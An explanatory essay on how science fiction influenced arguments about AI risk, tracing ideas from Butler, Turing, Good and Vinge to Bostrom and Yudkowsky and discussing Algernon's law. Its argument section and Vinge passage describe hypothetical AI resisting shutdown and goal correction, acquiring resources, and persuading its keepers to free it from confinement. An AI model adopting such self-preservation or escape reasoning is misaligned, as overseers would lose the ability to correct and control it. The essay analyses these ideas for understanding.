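# How science fiction and fantasy shape arguments about AI risk

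## What the dispute is about

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that machines might outthink people and that people might then lose control of them. Novelists and film-makers have explored the same idea, and the arguments and the stories share premises, images and much vocabulary. Critics often count this overlap against the arguments, while defenders tend to reply that a hypothesis can be true regardless of where it came from.

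In a London lecture, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks put the doubters' case against *Superintelligence* (2014), a best-selling book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, called the book "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis. He likened Bostrom's machine, which cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong, to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had made a similar charge in a 2016 talk, and others still make it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats AI doom as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* describes the fear as one of "a Hollywood-style war against humanity" and answers that AI depends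 on electricity, cooling and specialised chips, so cutting the power would stop the machine in most scenarios.

Defenders of arguments about AI risk find the comparison to science fiction exasperating. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics keep attacking the plots of films, and that some even attribute those plots to authors who had explicitly disowned them. According to Eden, nearly all careful writers on the subject reject the robot uprising as fantasy and see the danger in machines that are indifferent to people. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a lay introduction from 2016, addresses the comparison right after its opening definition, under the heading "Sounds a lot like science fiction". It answers with a list of scientists and executives who worry about superintelligence, without yet giving their reasons.

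### The argument without any story

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning in steps, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states two of the main claims carefully. With two background assumptions added at the start, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Minds are physical. Brains reason and plan by physical processes, so other physical systems could in principle do the same work.
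2. Human intelligence is not a ceiling. A machine could surpass the best human minds.
3. Machines may help to improve machines. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a capable enough AI could do it, and capability could then rise quickly.
4. Goals do not follow from intelligence. A very capable machine need not care about what people care about.
5. Many different goals make resources and survival useful. A machine could therefore resist being switched off without any hostility to anyone.
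6. Control may fail. People may specify the machine's goal badly, notice too late, and be unable to correct a system that plans better than they do.

The conclusion is that building such machines risks a permanent loss of human control and, at worst, extinction. The size of the risk is a separate question. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance of holding in the form needed for the conclusion, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of all six at about 26 per cent (0.8^6). A low enough figure for just one premise could bring the combined chance close to zero.

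A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Pocket calculators and chess programs don't qualify, because each beats people at only one thing. The case that such a mind is possible rests partly on evolution. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, with minor changes to the brain, and the gap between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation. Human brains may have stopped growing because larger heads would not fit through the birth canal, a limit that doesn't apply to a data centre. The human maximum therefore looks like an accident of anatomy, though this is no evidence that anyone knows how to build something better. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence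 hype* also raises the worry that the word "superintelligence" treats several distinct capacities as a single quantity that can simply increase.

An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which machines design better machines, so that capability rises faster and faster. The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and he thought the outcome might be utopia or extermination. Good (1966) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, arguing that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines.

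In the FAQ's worked example, an AI starts out making forty breakthroughs a year, or about one every nine days, and each breakthrough speeds it up by about a tenth. By the end of March it is making one every second. The waits between breakthroughs form a geometric series. If each wait is nine tenths as long as the one before, they add up to no more than 9.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or about 91 days, however many breakthroughs there are. This result depends on the waits continuing to shrink by a tenth each time. If each new breakthrough is also harder to find, by just enough to cancel the gain in speed, the waits stay at nine days and there is no explosion. The FAQ presents the runaway case as one possibility to worry about among others, and logic alone can't settle which case would actually happen.

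The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. One may well call this man irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill.

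The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Neither version implies anything about which goals the machines people actually build will have, and a good deal of the disagreement is about that question. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her view contradicts the thesis if she means that intelligence guarantees decent values, but not if she means only that real systems will probably acquire them.

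Bostrom calls the fifth premise instrumental convergence. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, since a later self with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. Swoboda and colleagues add that it has reason to acquire resources and greater cognitive ability. Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself is a partial exception, because losing any one copy may not matter to it.

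The last premise combines the others. When people try to correct a badly specified goal, the system has reason to stop them, and if it is by then far more capable than they are, it can anticipate what they will try. The remark about cutting the power is a fair objection to raise against this step. Both the step and the objection can be explained without mentioning HAL or Hollywood.

### Four uses of a story

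A story can enter an argument of this kind in at least four ways, and much of the quarrel comes from running them together.

Fiction can suggest an idea. Good found it curious that his point about machines designing machines was so rarely made outside science fiction, and he said that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

A story can illustrate an idea that is supported by other means. Swoboda and colleagues use King Midas to show how a stated wish can differ from what the wisher wants. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat.

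People sometimes treat an event in a story as an observation and draw conclusions about the world from it. An event used this way is called *fictional evidence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, criticized the habit in an essay, and it is not confined to his side. Wilks, discussing whether people would rather deal with machines that follow moral rules or machines that calculate consequences, reminds "film buffs" that such calculations led HAL to decide to kill its crew. He also cites a survey about people's preferences, but the film is the only evidence he gives in the passage that a calculating machine is dangerous.

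Fiction can also supply the frame and vocabulary of an argument. Eden describes a run of press articles on AI illustrated with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face from *Terminator*. A reader who starts from that picture will ask whether machines are going to hate us, a question that is not in the six premises. This use of fiction is the hardest to spot because it works without anyone asserting anything.

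### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

Philosophers of science separate *discovery*, how someone came upon an idea, from *justification*, the reasons to believe it. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, traces the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" to Hans Reichenbach, who coined them in 1938. The two need not happen in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that they are usually understood as two approaches to a theory, developing it and assessing its worth. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin draws the line more strictly. For him, even descriptions of how scientists judged an idea belong to discovery, and only the approval that the idea deserves belongs to justification. On that view, the FAQ's list of worried scientists and the critics' scorn both describe how people received the idea. They may still be worth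 something as expert opinion, but they are no substitute for the experts' reasons.

Rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from is known as the *genetic fallacy*. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, classes it as a fallacy of relevance. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who is supposed to have first seen the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists have since confirmed the ring by experiment, so the dream no longer matters. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry on the Blog of the APA, gives another example. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later made use of that fact, but smoking does cause cancer.

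An idea's origin in fiction does not refute it, as basic probability theory shows. Suppose novelists would have written about rebellious machines whether or not real machines tend to rebel, simply because rebellion makes a good plot. Let H be the hypothesis that real machines tend to rebel, and S the existence of the stories. S is then equally likely whether or not H is true, so P(S | H) = P(S | not-H), and it follows that P(H | S) = P(H). In that case, the stories are evidence neither for nor against the hypothesis.

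But Boudry argues that a belief's origin is irrelevant only for someone who has independent grounds for the belief, as with a mathematical proof that its author found while drunk. Many beliefs have no such backing. At a séance, the glass slides across the Ouija board and spells out words, and the participants sincerely deny pushing it. Psychologists explain that people make tiny muscle movements without noticing. That explanation doesn't strictly disprove the spirits, but the sliding glass is no longer a reason to believe in them. Similarly, the sense that machine rebellion is obviously plausible could stop being a reason to believe it is, if that sense turned out to come from films.

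Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, reaches a conclusion close to Boudry's: an idea's source is irrelevant when the evidence is clear enough, but should be examined closely when it isn't. He adds that people tend to find support everywhere for an idea once they have it in their heads, which bears directly on ideas from fiction. They should therefore be very suspicious if they find that all the ideas they got from a discredited source have turned out to be right.

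So the origin of a hypothesis matters most when it explains why someone picked that hypothesis out of many and never examined the rest. Very capable machines might behave in many different ways. If a writer chose one of these because it was familiar from a film, and then collected arguments only for it, each argument might be sound and the choice still arbitrary. Wilks makes roughly this accusation against Bostrom. He asks why there should be a single dominant machine when several might cooperate, and why its goals should be fixed, and he observes that HAL was alone and had a fixed goal. His only evidence of influence is the resemblance, since, as he concedes, Bostrom mentions no science fiction at that point. Two years before the book, Bostrom had also published a reason to expect fixed goals, the one about later selves given above, along with a list of situations in which an agent would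 change its goals. Whether that reason is good does not depend on Kubrick's film. Wilks's question about several cooperating machines is also fair, regardless of whether the film influenced Bostrom.

The *story-free restatement* is a simple way to keep these matters apart. A reader removes every reference to fiction from an argument, writes out what remains as premises and a conclusion, and checks whether the argument still holds. Without Midas, Swoboda and colleagues' claim that goals are hard to specify remains, but it needs support from real cases. Removing HAL from Wilks's remark about calculating machines leaves the survey intact but the danger without an example. The reader also has to replace words taken from stories, such as a machine "uprising", with a description of what the machine does and why it would do it.

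The numbered argument above is a restatement of this kind, and each borrowing can be treated the same way, from *Flowers for Algernon* to the robot laws. But deleting a story leaves behind the hypothesis that the story singled out, and a list of premises doesn't show the alternatives that nobody wrote down. For each borrowing, one also has to ask what else might have happened instead of the plot, and whether anyone has looked for such alternatives.

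## Which came first, the stories or the arguments

Four kinds of historical evidence bear on whether a writer borrowed from a story when making an argument about AI. The story has to be older than the argument. The writer has to have known the story, and it helps a great deal if the writer says so. The argument should also use a premise peculiar to the story, one that somebody who had never read it would be unlikely to think of.

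The last test is the hardest to pass. A teacher has good reason to suspect copying if two pupils both write that the capital of France is Lyon, but not if both write that it is Paris. Anyone can see that machines keep getting better, so a novelist and a mathematician may both start from that fact without having read each other. An acknowledgement isn't conclusive either, because an author may mention a novel only to help readers picture something. In each case below, fiction may have supplied a premise of the argument, illustrated a conclusion that the author reached by other means, or only prompted the author to think about the subject.

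### Butler, *Erewhon* and Turing

Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote the oldest text in this history, *Darwin Among the Machines*. The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed it as a letter on 13 June 1863. The letter treated machinery as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that their usefulness to people played the part that natural selection plays in nature. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would one day do for machines what intellect had done for people. More people every day were spending their lives tending machines. Butler concluded that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

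Butler's argument does not require the machines to be hostile. He expected them to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, since they would need someone to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He still ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. In 1865 he published a very different view in the same newspaper, that machines are extensions of the human body and help people evolve.

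Butler made his argument nine years before he published the story. The 1863 letter is a half-joking argument, and Butler's starting point was biology. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection, includes a dialogue on Darwin that its introductory note describes as the earliest results of his study of Darwin's works. Primrose's *Butler and Mesopotamia* (1960) cites a preface in which Butler identified the letter as the first part of *Erewhon*, which he published in 1872. In the novel, a traveller carrying a watch reaches a country that has outlawed machinery. According to Sci Phi Journal, he may face trial for bringing machinery back, and he studies an old text called "The Book of the Machines" to find out why the country forbids it. A watch had already appeared in the letter, as the small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.

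Alan Turing cited the novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. Supposing that thinking machines were possible, he thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in the novel.

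Turing's talk passes the first three tests, because *Erewhon* is older and Turing had read it and named it. It fails the fourth, because its reasoning would be the same without *Erewhon*, which serves only as an illustration. Butler expected machines to rule because of selection and people's growing dependence on them, while Turing expected it because machines would come to think better than people do. The closest overlap is a remark in Butler's letter that no machine dies in every part at once, which is easy to notice about machines.

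In a broadcast the same year, Turing made a similar point without citing a novel. He said that pigs or rats might in principle supersede people, but that the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Wilks quotes part of this broadcast at the start of his lecture, including Turing's suggestion that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The objection that people could switch the machines off is therefore about as old as the modern argument. Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), called such passages "comic-strip stuff", while Diane Proudfoot reads them as gentle mockery with a serious edge.

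### The superhuman child

Butler wrote about machines with superior power and self-control but said little about superior intellect. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, the science fiction writer says that critics generally consider J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) the first fictional treatment of superintelligence. In the novel, a famous cricketer resolves to raise a son without any habits so that he can teach the boy to be an exceptional player. The son, Victor Stott, has an enormous head and a superhuman mind, but dies before he can do much with it. HILOBROW's *SEMIOPUNK (3)* (2023) lists the novel's successors, among them Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John*, Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* and Chiang's own "Understand".

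Chiang asks what had to happen before anyone could have this idea. The old picture of nature as a ladder placed people between animals and angels, but nobody expected anything to climb it. In the nineteenth century, Lamarck and then Darwin argued that species change. Darwin stressed that evolution branches without a goal, but most people saw it as upward progress. Chiang thinks that only then could anyone imagine a being that was more than human but not supernatural. Francis Galton suggested that mental ability could be measured, and by 1905 Alfred Binet had a questionnaire for measuring it in children. Beresford wrote his book soon afterwards. A review in Strange Horizons notes that the book is also full of eugenics and craniology, the study of skulls.

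The *Superintelligence FAQ* argues for superintelligence by extending a single line of intelligence from chimpanzees through people to something beyond them, and Beresford's novel relies on the same line. Both could have taken it from evolutionary biology and mental testing, so the resemblance does not show that writers on AI risk borrowed it from the novel. The idea may still be mistaken, since Chiang points out that psychologists dispute what "intelligence" means and how far anyone can measure it, and that the term may end up like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If so, the mistake comes from popular Darwinism and psychometrics, and removing the fiction from the argument will not correct it.

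*Odd John* (1935) shows that a story can resemble a later argument without any evidence that it influenced it. Stapledon's narrator refers to Victor Stott as a real historical person, so Stapledon knew the earlier book. His prodigy is more practical than Victor. He learns to fight after meeting a bully, and after interviewing an industrialist he decides that wealth is the best route to independence and power. Bostrom's work on instrumental convergence includes much the same idea, that resources are useful for a great many goals. But people could easily arrive at this idea independently, and there is no documented connection between Bostrom's version and Stapledon's.

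Beresford contributed at most the image of one vastly superior mind among ordinary people. Neither Good's reference list nor Vinge's, both discussed below, includes his novel.

### Machines that design better machines

The intelligence explosion is a better candidate for a premise borrowed from fiction. In *RADIUM AGE AI*, Glenn (2022) finds the pros and cons of artificial intelligence explored in stories from the decades just before the first modern computers. Two stories by the American writer John W. Campbell come very close to the later argument. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), invaders from space kill off humanity, and the surviving machines create a successor of pure energy, which defeats the invaders. In "The Machine" (1935), people ask their thinking machines to work out how to build a better one. Progress is slow at first, then speeds up as the machine improves itself. The story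 describes an intelligence explosion without using the term, twenty-four years before Good's 1959 report.

Good knew that the idea appeared in science fiction, because he complained in his paper that people seldom raised it anywhere else. He drafted the paper by April 1963, and writers date it to 1965 or 1966. In it he also mentions a story, without naming it, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He treats this as an objection to his argument and answers that even a selfish machine could improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, and so never have to make way for a rival.

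Good cites three works for the explosion itself, all his own: a 1951 book review, the 1959 report and a 1962 essay. His reference list has more than a hundred entries, none of them fiction. Good (1962) argues that because the human form took only about a million years to evolve, most of the work must lie in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one that matched the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that stage.

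In the later paper, Good also answers B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make people the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build one far more intelligent than any man for about twice the money.

The evidence doesn't show whether Good took the premise from fiction or reached it independently. Campbell's stories came earlier, and Good evidently read science fiction. He acknowledged that the idea was common there, but he didn't say that he had found it there. The premise also follows in one step from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking could easily have taken that step unaided.

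It matters little whether the stories or the arguments came first. Good shares with Campbell the claim that a better designer can design better machines, which is the easiest part of his argument to accept. The size and cost of each improvement are doubtful. Good based these on his estimate of the step from a lizard to a baby to Newton, and on his guess about doubling the budget. A critic should attack those numbers, neither of which comes from a story.

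### Vinge and the opaque wall

Vernor Vinge was a novelist as well as a mathematician at San Diego State University, so in his case the person making the argument certainly knew the stories. His "Bookworm, Run!", which Campbell published in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to receive the same treatment. According to Chiang, in the 1960s Vinge submitted a story about a superintelligent character, and Campbell rejected it with the note "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

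Vinge later turned this difficulty into a claim about the real future. He began with a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He made the full statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that existing models of the world would fail once it arrived. He thought science fiction writers might have been the first to notice, because their trade was to extrapolate technology in detail. They had once been able to set their unknowable futures millions of years ahead, but now they "felt an opaque wall across the future" close to the present.

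Nine of the thirty numbered sources in Vinge's paper are works of fiction, two of them his own. He uses most of them as illustrations, such as Greg Bear's "Blood Music" for a world that changes within hours. He bases the forecast itself on the steady improvement of computer hardware over previous decades. He also reports a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if they were right, the Singularity might never happen. He traces the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann rather than to a story. Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history,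 though Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

The wall, however, does come from the experience of writing fiction. A novelist has to invent what a character does and says, so a character cleverer than the author is a real problem. Vinge could have separated this problem from the claim that nobody can predict anything about a cleverer being, which doesn't follow from it. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, because if he could, he would play as well as a grandmaster, but he can safely predict that he will lose. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, using Garry Kasparov as the example.

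If we can foresee nothing beyond Vinge's wall, we cannot foresee that a superintelligence would acquire resources and resist being switched off. The six-premise argument works only if we can predict the result, even if we cannot predict the individual moves. Vinge himself did not treat the wall as completely opaque, since he went on to discuss human extinction as one possible result.

A writer's difficulty in imagining superintelligence is also not evidence of when it will arrive. Writers had faced this problem for eighty years before Vinge's paper. In Beresford's 1911 novel, written before computers existed, a character already objects that Victor's further development is "inconceivable", and Chiang shows that later writers usually avoided the problem by killing the prodigy. According to Vinge, the change by 1993 was that careful extrapolation now led to this problem in the near future,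 so the question of timing again depends on hardware.

In one place, though, Vinge's storytelling does supply a premise, which is that a confined superintelligence would want to get out. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping such a machine safely locked up, and Vinge wanted to show that this would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The advantage in speed is plain, since a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. But readers also accept, without noticing, that the prisoner wants to get out, because they would want to get out themselves. A machine would need a reason to want this, and Vinge gives none at this point. Bostrom tried to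 supply one in 2012 with his argument for instrumental convergence.

In the same paper, the novelist Vinge quoted a famous paragraph by the statistician Good but left out Good's two sentences acknowledging science fiction. The quotation stops just before them and resumes with a different passage.

The link from Vinge to Yudkowsky is the best documented, since Yudkowsky has described it himself. By his own account, he first read about the Singularity as a teenager in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories. He was struck by the note accompanying "Bookworm, Run!", in which Vinge discussed his failure to write the sequel and what that failure implied. Yudkowsky thus found an argument printed between the stories. The fiction led him to that argument, and it also helps explain why he took up this future rather than another.

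### From the arguments back into fiction

Ideas have also travelled from scientists to novelists and film-makers, most famously in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Good advised Kubrick on computers for the film, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits HAL's neural networks to work that Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky would do in the 1980s. This complicates Wilks's comparison of HAL with Bostrom's machine. Bostrom's argument is partly based on Good's, so the two machines could be alike because Good influenced both, even if Bostrom took nothing from the film. However, HAL never designs a better computer, so the film does not dramatize Good's main idea.

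Some scientists wrote the fiction themselves. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *The Tale of the Big Computer* under a pseudonym in 1966, and Vinge lists it among the works that spread the idea. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about machine intelligence in a non-fiction book, *Summa Technologiae* (1964). According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, many of the book's themes also appear in his fiction, and machine intelligence is the subject of *Golem XIV* (1973). A full English translation of the *Summa* appeared only in 2014, so the book is an unlikely source for most of the English-language arguments.

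Vinge's theory also created a problem for his own novels. If superintelligence is coming soon, a story about humans in the far future needs an explanation for its absence. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) set out several scenarios for computing. In one, hardware and software reach an equilibrium, and under it he listed his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, which takes place thousands of years afterwards. The Singularity was a separate scenario, which he said he had been "peddling for a long time".

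Chiang observes that since 1993 the technological singularity has largely replaced the biological prodigy in science fiction, and that it has become a trope in Silicon Valley as well. Eden complains that Hollywood attached the word "singularity" to stories about hostile robots, and notes that scientists and philosophers have used films to explain what they mean by it. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) had already introduced the fear of computers through the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines.

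The idea of banning machines passed from argument into fiction and back. In 1863 Butler demanded the destruction of all machines, and in 1872 he made a ban on them part of a novel. Frank Herbert's *Dune*, from the 1960s, has a law against machines that imitate the human mind. The law follows a war called the Butlerian Jihad, whose name many readers take as a tribute to Butler. Vinge later cited *Dune* when he rejected a ban. He argued that it would only ensure that somebody else got the machines first, because every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage. His argument is about economic and military rivalry, and its strength doesn't depend on Herbert's novel.

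| Idea | Earliest story found | Earliest argument found | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines come to rule over people | *Erewhon*, 1872 | Butler's letter, 1863 | Butler reused the letter in the novel; Turing named the novel in 1951 |
| A mind far above the human level | *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, 1911 | Turing's talks, 1951 | None found |
| Machines design better machines, faster and faster | Campbell's "The Machine", 1935; a simpler version in "The Last Evolution", 1932 | Good's report, 1959; he also cites his own review of 1951 | Good said the idea was common in science fiction, but named no story as his source |
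| Superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable | Vinge's rejected story, 1960s | Vinge's *Omni* column, 1983; von Neumann's "singularity", in print from 1958, concerned ordinary progress | Vinge drew on the experience of science fiction writers; Yudkowsky met the idea in Vinge's story collection |

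## Flowers for Algernon and the price of raised intelligence

Victor Stott, the prodigy in Beresford's novel, is born with his superhuman mind, while Charlie Gordon, in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, gets his from an operation. Keyes published the story in a magazine in 1959 and expanded it into a novel in 1966. Thirty years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to write about AI risk, named a rule about human enhancement after the mouse in the story. He therefore knew the story, but it is less clear whether he took anything from it except the name.

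### Charlie, his doctors and the mouse

Charlie has an intellectual disability and an IQ of 68, and he badly wants to be clever. Researchers have already operated on a mouse called Algernon, which now beats him at solving mazes. They perform the same operation on Charlie, and within months his intelligence roughly triples. Keyes tells the story through Charlie's progress reports, in which the spelling and grammar improve as his intelligence rises.

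Charlie soon overtakes the people who made him clever. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024), an essay on stories of this kind, describes a scene in which Professor Nemur, the head of the project, explains the causes of Charlie's disability to other scientists. Charlie interrupts to ask about a theory published a few days earlier in the *Hindu Journal of Psychopathology*. None of them has read it, because it has not yet been translated into English. Charlie discovers how few languages they can read and decides that they are frauds.

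Algernon then grows erratic and starts to lose its skill. Charlie investigates and finds that the more an operation raises intelligence, the faster the gain disappears. The mouse dies, and Charlie's spelling mistakes return. In his last report, he asks someone to put flowers on Algernon's grave.

The plot depends on four fictional premises: intelligence is a single quantity, a medical procedure can raise it a great deal, the gain also brings harm, and emotions don't develop as fast as intellect. Because of the last, Charlie can master several languages and still not know how to act with the woman he loves.

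Other writers have kept only some of these premises. In Thomas M. Disch's *Camp Concentration*, according to Reactor, a drug turns prisoners into geniuses while it destroys their bodies. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), the Earth drifts out of a field that had slowed nerve cells for millions of years, and every person and animal permanently becomes several times smarter. The narrator of Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) receives an experimental hormone after nearly drowning. His gains don't fade either, and he dies only because a second enhanced patient defeats him.

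The author therefore decides what harm follows from raised intelligence, and a decline has literary advantages. It gives the story an ending, and it spares Keyes from writing a character whose intelligence increasingly exceeds his own, the difficulty that stopped Vinge's sequel about the enhanced human.

### The reasoning behind Algernon's law

At seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed in *Algernon's Law* that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The page, which he revised in 1999, is a guide to what he called neurohacking, the improvement of the mind through surgery and drugs.

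1. The human brain expanded enormously in the recent evolutionary past, so most of the machinery behind human thought is new.
2. New machinery has had little time to become entangled with everything else. Evolution should therefore still find it fairly easy to improve.
3. Improvement has nevertheless almost stopped. The major mutations seem to have happened already, and average intelligence creeps upwards at best.
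4. If a simple mutation could make people far more intelligent, it must also have side effects that outweigh the benefit. Otherwise it would already have spread.

The last step depends on how fast a useful mutation spreads, and *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives figures for this. Suppose that one person in 10,000 carries the mutation and that carriers leave a fraction *s* more descendants than others. The odds of carrying it then grow by a factor of about 1 + *s* in each generation. For half the population to carry it, the odds have to grow about ten-thousandfold, which takes roughly ln(10,000) ÷ *s*, or 9.2 ÷ *s*, generations. With an advantage of 10 per cent, that is 92 generations, or 2,300 years. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it is 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, not far short of the age of our species.

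Algernon's law is fairly convincing for major improvements but much less so for minor ones, because a mutation with a large benefit has had plenty of time to spread, while one with a slight benefit may still be spreading.

The word "simple" also needs care. The evolutionary argument covers only changes that are simple genetically, but Charlie's doctors, and most people who hope to enhance intelligence, are interested in what is simple to do. Surgeons can implant an electrode, for example, which no gene can grow.

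Yudkowsky himself listed exceptions to his law. People can live with some evolutionary disadvantages. A designer could combine several changes that are harmful on their own but compensate for one another, a combination that evolution would need aeons to assemble. What benefits a person's genes does not always benefit the person. He also thought that a general loss of ability might be worth accepting for an extraordinary gain in one area. He compared his law to Murphy's law, which is dangerous for engineers to ignore, and wrote that people could get around it but not "by accident".

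He had little direct evidence, and his main example was himself. He got an exceptional test score at eleven, his mental energy collapsed about a year later, and he attributed both to a single quirk in his brain. He later realised that the statistics on his score were worthless, because he had skipped a grade and the test's organisers had compared him with the wrong children. He also admitted that he had put most of the supporting details into words only after he had the theory. He has since disowned the page as a product of his reckless youth. The evolutionary argument doesn't depend on his case, though, and others have taken it further.

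Algernon's law doesn't depend on Keyes's novel either. Charlie declines because his operation stops working, which has nothing to do with natural selection. If he had stayed brilliant for life, but in a way that would have left a Stone Age hunter with fewer children, he would have fitted the law. The law gives no reason to expect that the gains from an operation will fade, let alone that bigger gains will fade faster. Yudkowsky would have made the same argument without the novel. He wrote that if he had never come across it and a term of Douglas Hofstadter's, he would probably have called himself a victim of the "Frustration-Based Evolutionary Balancing Effect".

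The name may still affect how people understand the argument. Readers who remember Charlie will expect raised intelligence to have terrible consequences, whereas a "net evolutionary disadvantage" could be as mild as a bigger appetite. *What is Algernon's Law?*, a personal web page, criticizes the incompatible ways people use the law. Some treat it as strict and others as a loose guideline, and some extend it to every biological enhancement.

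### Three ways past the objection

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, both then at Oxford, turned the reasoning into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the enhancement probably has an unnoticed drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer, which they call changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions. All three apply to greater mathematical ability.

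A trade-off has changed if a drawback that was too harmful for our ancestors is tolerable now. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, but they had to notice predators at the edge of their vision. The brain handles numbers with circuits closely connected to those for spatial attention, so a treatment might improve someone's arithmetic by sharpening that attention while reducing peripheral awareness. The loss of awareness could have killed a hunter, but an accountant would hardly notice it. Anderson's *Brain Wave* happens to contain an answer of this type, because its animals had evolved brains strong enough to work against the field, and then the field went away.

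Value discordance means that people want things that natural selection doesn't favor. Even if a talent for mathematics still leads to fewer children today, someone who loves mathematics could reasonably want it. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this answer only when there is a plausible idea of how the change would reduce a person's number of descendants. Otherwise, the unexplained disadvantage could turn out to be a serious illness.

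Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what evolution can build. Living cells work with proteins in water, and it is very unlikely that they could ever have produced a high-performance silicon chip. Someone with such a chip connected to their brain could have abilities that no mutation would provide. But one still has to check that evolution could not have reached the same result by another route. For example, brains might have evolved to do fast arithmetic with ordinary nerve cells, so one also has to explain why they didn't. The answer may be that our ancestors had little use for fast arithmetic.

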